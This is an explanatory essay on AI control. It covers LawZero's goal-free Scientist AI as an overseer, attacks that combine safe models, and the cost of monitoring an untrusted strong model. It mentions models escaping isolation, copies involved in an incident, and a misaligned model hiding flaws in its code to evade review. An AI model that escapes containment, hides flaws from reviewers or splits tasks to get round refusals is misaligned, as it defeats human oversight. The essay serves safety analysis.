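Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads research at the non-profit LawZero, proposes building AI that has knowledge but no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act in the world) and *goal-directedness*, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

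The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability that Y is correct by averaging over the theories T:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T).

For example, the company might ask whether a change to its shop would expose customer records. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent under one theory, which has a weight of 0.25, and 2 per cent under another, which has a weight of 0.75. The answer is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.09, or 9 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 2 per cent and given the company false reassurance.

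Today's language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that people like. Bengio and his co-authors think both steps can produce goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it. If a web page says a product is safe, the system would consider whether the product is safe or the author wanted to sell it. Its task would be to explain the sentence rather than repeat it. Its training would also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer.

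LawZero wants to use Scientist AI as a check on untrusted agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. AI control usually relies on an overseer that people trust because it is weak. Bengio and colleagues want an overseer at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get round it. This would close the gap in ability that makes oversight difficult, but the developer would need an argument that a very capable system can be trusted.

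### The 2026 safety case

LawZero published a formal version of that argument in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

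The inequality resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, with C in place of 1/q, except that nobody chooses C the way a quantilizer's designer chooses q. The safety case gives reasons to think that C and R are small but does not measure either. R should be small because serious harm would require the predictor to give many false reassurances that fit together. C should be small because training never favours a predictor for its effects on the world. Both reasons are plausible, but the strength of the result depends on them.

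The safety case also gives no algorithm for separating facts from people's claims, only a list of what that step must achieve. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the formal case rests on assumptions, which the team has proposed experiments to test. LawZero (2026) later announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale. By mid-2026, the project had a detailed argument but was still developing the system it describes.

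### Asking a predictor for a plan

A system without goals can still give a dangerous answer. Suppose the company asks an honest predictor what program an excellent engineer would write to reduce fraud. The predictor might correctly describe a program that trains a powerful optimizer, and the company would have that optimizer once it ran the program.

Bengio and his co-authors raised a similar objection themselves in 2025. A user could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. They also warned that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because the plans most likely to succeed might include steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

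The Scientist AI proposal's main safeguard against harmful answers is to have another copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to lead to harm. The proposal also suggests asking what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or can't influence events. This helps to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result, but does less to prevent harm from a plan that would be dangerous if anyone followed it. According to the proposal, technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

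This reply makes safety depend less on the predictor's motives and more on its accuracy. To check the fraud program, the second copy has to predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. A developer who filters a quantilizer's plans faces the same difficulty. Scientist AI can express its uncertainty and withhold the answer, but if it did so for every program that trains a model, the company would lose much of the AI's help with technical work. Scientist AI could also honestly rate a harmful program as safe if its data contained no evidence of the danger.

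The 2026 safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, and excludes human misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero says it is now working on such agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that if training created an optimizer inside the predictor, that optimizer could do serious harm only through a long series of coordinated errors, which the bound makes unlikely. But they concede that the predictor's network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words and that nobody could inspect.

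### Limited models in combination

A predictor without goals and a simple program that carries out its answers may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that language models can have the same problem. A capable model that refuses harmful work and a weak one that accepts it can do more harm together than either can alone. Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) attributes the gain from combining models to the stronger model's answers, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI agents. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) found no reliable defence that kept mistaken blocks acceptably rare.

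Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough. This matters for filtered models, because evidence that one model lacks a capability is little evidence that a system including other models lacks it. If the company's agent has no knowledge of virology but can send questions to a model that has it, the agent can still use that knowledge.

Containment can keep a removed capability from coming back in this way. The company would have to block its agent's access to web search and other models, at least for tasks that don't need them. Removal also helps where containment fails, because someone who steals a model's weights still has to find the missing knowledge and supply it.

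Removing capabilities also leaves the safeguards with fewer harms to stop. If the company removes the agent's knowledge of virology and blocks outside sources, its reviewers can spend less time looking for signs that the agent is helping someone make a biological weapon. If Scientist AI works as LawZero hopes, the company would have to allow for its overseer's mistakes but not for deliberate deception. The reviewers would still have to check the code the agent writes for hidden flaws and find out what any model it trains can do.

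## The cost of a monitored strong model against a weaker one

Even after the software company has limited what its newer model knows and can access, engineers still have to review the code it writes. Their time costs money, and so do the other safeguards. The company could avoid most of this expense by going back to its older model. Whether it should depends on how much more useful the newer model is and how much of that advantage the safeguards use up.

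### A comparison at equal risk

Without safeguards, the newer model would be more useful than the older one but also more dangerous. A fair comparison is therefore between the older model, with the few safeguards it needs, and the newer model, with enough safeguards to make it about as safe.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers, in thousands of dollars a month:

| | Newer model with safeguards | Older model |
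|---|---|---|
| Value of the work it could do | 100 | 60 |
| Work lost to safeguards (5%) | −5 | 0 |
| Running cost | −20 | −5 |
| Monitoring (20% of running cost) | −4 | 0 |
| Net value | 71 | 55 |

The newer model comes out ahead by 16. If the safeguards block a share b of its work instead of 5 per cent, its net value is

100 × (1 − b) − 24,

which equals 55 when b is 0.21. The newer model therefore loses its advantage once safeguards block more than 21 per cent of its output. The cost of automatic monitoring matters less. With 5 per cent of the work blocked, monitoring would have to cost as much as running the model itself before the two options came out even.

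The table leaves out the cost of the people who review the newer model's work and the engineers who build its safeguards. The company can spend at most $16,000 a month more on them than it would with the older model. At $100 an hour, that pays for 160 hours, or about one full-time engineer.

The comparison also assumes that the company can make the newer model as safe as the older one. In simulations, *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) found that a strict target for both safety and usefulness could be met in 90 per cent of set-ups with an honest agent, but only 35 per cent with a stealthy one.

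### Computing for monitoring

The 20 per cent in the table is OpenAI's estimate, from August 2026, of how much computing its expanded monitoring adds to the *inference* (running a trained model) that it covers. The overhead varied substantially between kinds of work. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter of its inference, the overhead would be 5 per cent of its total inference computing.

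OpenAI reduces the overhead of monitoring by saving its most thorough checks for suspicious cases. Training can also continue before every investigation is finished, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, which summarises OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This reduces delays, but some investigations may finish too late.

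By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If monitoring added 20 per cent, it would cost about $120 a day, or a little over an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Automatic monitoring is therefore fairly cheap as long as it rarely needs a person's attention.

### Human review

People may not be able to review what AI writes as fast as it writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that other people normally review before the changes go in. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

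By the end, active developers were each writing about twice as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automatic review:

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
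| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests with a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. So each reviewer was doing about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of their extra work was approving changes without comment.

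AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues caution that the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways they couldn't measure.

If this company had held back every change that no person had reviewed, it would have lost 32 per cent of its changes, more than the 21 per cent at which the newer model loses its advantage in the example. The newer model's net value would have been 68 − 24 = 44, compared with 55 for the older one. This is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers might have got through more if the company had insisted, and the changes they skipped may have been the least valuable. An older model's code also needs some review. Still, a strict rule about human review could be enough to determine which model has the higher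 net value.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The April figure comes to roughly $19 per pull request, so monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add about $4. A 15-minute review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour would add $25, more than the AI cost to write the change.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped as human review declined. For example, the company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But this is weak evidence about an untrusted model, because developers reverse a change only when they notice something wrong with it, and a misaligned model would try to hide the flaws in its changes. The researchers also note that their measures miss security incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The company was an unusually favourable case, with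 unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers think human review prevents AI from delivering the promised gains, while others want people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. A middle position is to have people review only certain changes, such as those that affect payments or passwords. That would suit a company with an untrusted model better than dropping human review, but the company would need a reliable way to find the changes that need review.

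### Delays and engineering

OpenAI has not published what its new safeguards cost to build, but it said that securing its research systems took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays". In mid-August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow the release of new models.

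Some delays come from problems that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice in 2026, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. If the software company had to stop using its newer model for 25 days a year, the model's average net value would fall from 71 to about 66. If the company used the older model on those days, the average would be about 70. Keeping a trusted model available therefore makes the loss from pauses much smaller. OpenAI may have lost more from its pauses than this suggests, because later research depends on the training runs it stopped.

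Engineering is mostly an upfront cost. Suppose the company pays $96,000 to build an isolated environment and write a safety case for its newer model. With an advantage of $16,000 a month, the company would need six months to earn the money back, and longer if it also pays reviewers. By then a stronger model may be available, and the company would have to check whether the restrictions still hold for it.

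A large developer can spread the cost of shared systems over far more work, but some costs, such as those of the safety cases OpenAI requires for its agents' research tasks, grow with the number of jobs.

### What a weaker model gives up

In the example, the older model's work is worth 60 per cent as much as the newer model's, but the real gap depends on the models and the task. On Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, Mythos 5 scored 80 per cent as high as the stronger Model 2. On Irregular's benchmark of longer cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra.

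The older model is the better choice in the example if its work is worth more than 76. It would therefore be better with a gap like the one between Anthropic's models, and much worse with a gap like the one between OpenAI's. Test scores don't translate directly into dollars, but a developer can't assume that every new generation is worth the extra safeguards.

Time horizons are another way to measure the gap. If they doubled every 4.7 months for the company's work, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks in early 2026, a leading model from 4.7 months ago could handle tasks about half as long as today's. This gap doesn't matter if all the company's tasks are short enough for both models, but it matters a great deal if most are too long for the older model but not for today's. The estimate comes from tasks with a clear test of success, so it may not apply to work where success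 is harder to judge.

The effect of a new model is hard to find in a real company's output. Three generations of Claude models came out during the study by He and colleagues, and many developers regarded the last two as major advances. The researchers could not separate the effects of these models from the general growth in AI use. An invented release date they tested, in August 2025, seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company's records also didn't show which model each developer was using.

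The newer models may still have made a difference, but we don't know how much the company would have lost by keeping an older one. Experience seems to have mattered too. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and had roughly doubled after nine months. Some of that later gain might have been possible without newer models, although the most productive developers may simply have used AI more.

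A model one generation old isn't necessarily trusted. GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than Astra, but copies of it took part in the Hugging Face incident. A company that wants a model that needs few safeguards may have to go back several generations and give up much more capability than the difference between neighbouring models.

The stronger model doesn't always cost more to run, either. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack, a typical successful run cost about 60 per cent less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. If the newer model's running cost in the example fell by the same proportion, its net value would rise from 71 to about 86. The cost per finished task is the useful figure, because a model that is cheap to run may not save money if it fails three times and an engineer then has to do the work.

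### When the weaker model is the better choice

The older model is usually the better choice for routine work, because the newer model has little advantage there. Suppose the company wants short summaries of customer complaints, and the older model's summaries are worth 95 per cent as much as the newer model's. The older model's net value is then 90, compared with 71 for the newer model.

The older model can also be the better choice when checking the work takes longer than doing it. If an engineer could write a small change in ten minutes but would need fifteen to check that an untrusted model hadn't hidden a flaw in it, the company gains nothing by using the newer model. The engineer could write the change, or have the older model write it and check only for accidental mistakes.

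Small differences in risk matter much more in work where a single failure would be irreversible. Suppose a failure would cost the company $100 million. The newer model's advantage of $16,000 a month disappears if, even with safeguards, its monthly chance of causing that failure is 0.016 percentage points higher than the older model's. Few companies could measure a difference that small, about 1 in 6,000. The company also can't rely on catching a first attempt and improving its safeguards afterwards.

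But the older model might still make an irreversible mistake. If the task is to delete old customer records, for instance, the safest choice may be to let neither model do it. A model could list the records to delete, and an employee could check the list and a backup before deleting anything.

The company doesn't have to use the same model for everything. Suppose half its work is routine and both models do that half equally well, so the older model gets 50 of its 60 from routine work. If the company gives the routine half to the older model and the rest to the newer one, and the costs divide in the same way, the net value is

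(50 − 2.5) + (47.5 − 12) = 83.

Splitting the tasks between the two models is better than using either model alone, and reviewers have only half as much untrusted work to check. But the company has to sort the tasks correctly, and an engineer in a hurry may send a routine task to the newer model anyway.

### Competition

A competitor might use the newer model without safeguards. In the example, this would bring in 100 − 20 = 80 a month, at a higher risk. Compared with that, the company gives up 9 a month if it uses the newer model with safeguards, and 25 if it stays with the older model.

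*Alignment tax*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this kind of cost an alignment tax or safety tax, the extra cost of making AI aligned rather than leaving it unaligned. Christiano says people can either find ways to pay the tax, for example by agreeing that every developer will pay it, or reduce it. In this example, AI control reduces the tax from 25 to 9, as long as the cost of reviewers and engineering doesn't use up the difference.

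Competition makes it hard to stay with a weak model, because developers with stronger ones can offer more for the same money. It also pushes developers to drop safeguards, although they gain less from that than from switching to a stronger model. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power and monitoring everything adds an overhead of 20 per cent, about 83 per cent (100/1.2) of that power is left for the work itself.

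*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model of this problem, in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. Each developer pays for all of its own safety work, but a disaster would also harm many other people. Developers therefore have a reason to spend less on safety than people as a whole would want.

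OpenAI's safeguards could come under this kind of pressure. The Next Web reported that the company is absorbing the cost of monitoring although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to slow down while its own safeguards held. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but expected its strength and duration to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

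### How the cost may change as AI improves

The 20 per cent overhead describes one company's monitoring in 2026. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) offers a way to think about how such an overhead could change. He asks how much investment in safety would be enough to avert the danger at each level of a technology's capability. The safety tax at that level is the ratio of this investment to the investment in capability, with both measured in the same units, such as dollars or researchers' time. A constant tax of 10 per cent, for example, means investing a tenth as much in safety as in capability at every level.

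Some safety problems are "once-and-done". After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in technology gives attackers new ways in, so defenders have to keep spending. *Safety tax functions* suggests that many problems combine the two, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller one indefinitely.

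Containment seems to be mostly an ongoing problem because it is largely computer security. OpenAI repeatedly had to strengthen its isolation in 2026 as its models found new ways out. Nobody yet has a dependable method for checking a model's aims. Such a method would be closer to a one-time solution, because developers could then relax some of their containment and monitoring.

The stronger model can remain the better choice even as the tax rises, because its work also becomes more valuable. Suppose the company's next model could do work worth 200 at the same running cost. Safeguards could then block about 60 per cent of its output before the older model became the better choice. This assumes that the company can make the new model as safe as the older one by spending more, which would be false if the new model were too capable for any known safeguard to contain.

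Cotton-Barratt also points out that safety is a matter of degree. More spending reduces the risk, so each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. For a well-understood problem, these curves lie close together, and a little more spending makes the technology much safer. He suggests that they may be far apart for AI, because we have little idea how hard the problem is. A developer that spends 20 per cent might then not know whether it is quite safe or in serious danger.

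Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak and then settle at a lower level. How hard it is for developers to keep putting enough resources into safety depends on how high the peak is, how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. In a follow-up post, *AI safety tax dynamics*, he argues that the most dangerous period will probably come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He adds that AI could change the tax by automating research, so it may help to speed up the beneficial uses of AI first. OpenAI made a similar choice on a small scale in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems before other research.

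If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, a developer's acceptance of a 20 per cent overhead now is little evidence of what it would do at the peak. In the example, an overhead of 200 per cent would reduce the newer model's net value to 35, and the company would do better to go back to the older model until the overhead fell. A developer competing to build the most capable AI might not be willing to wait.
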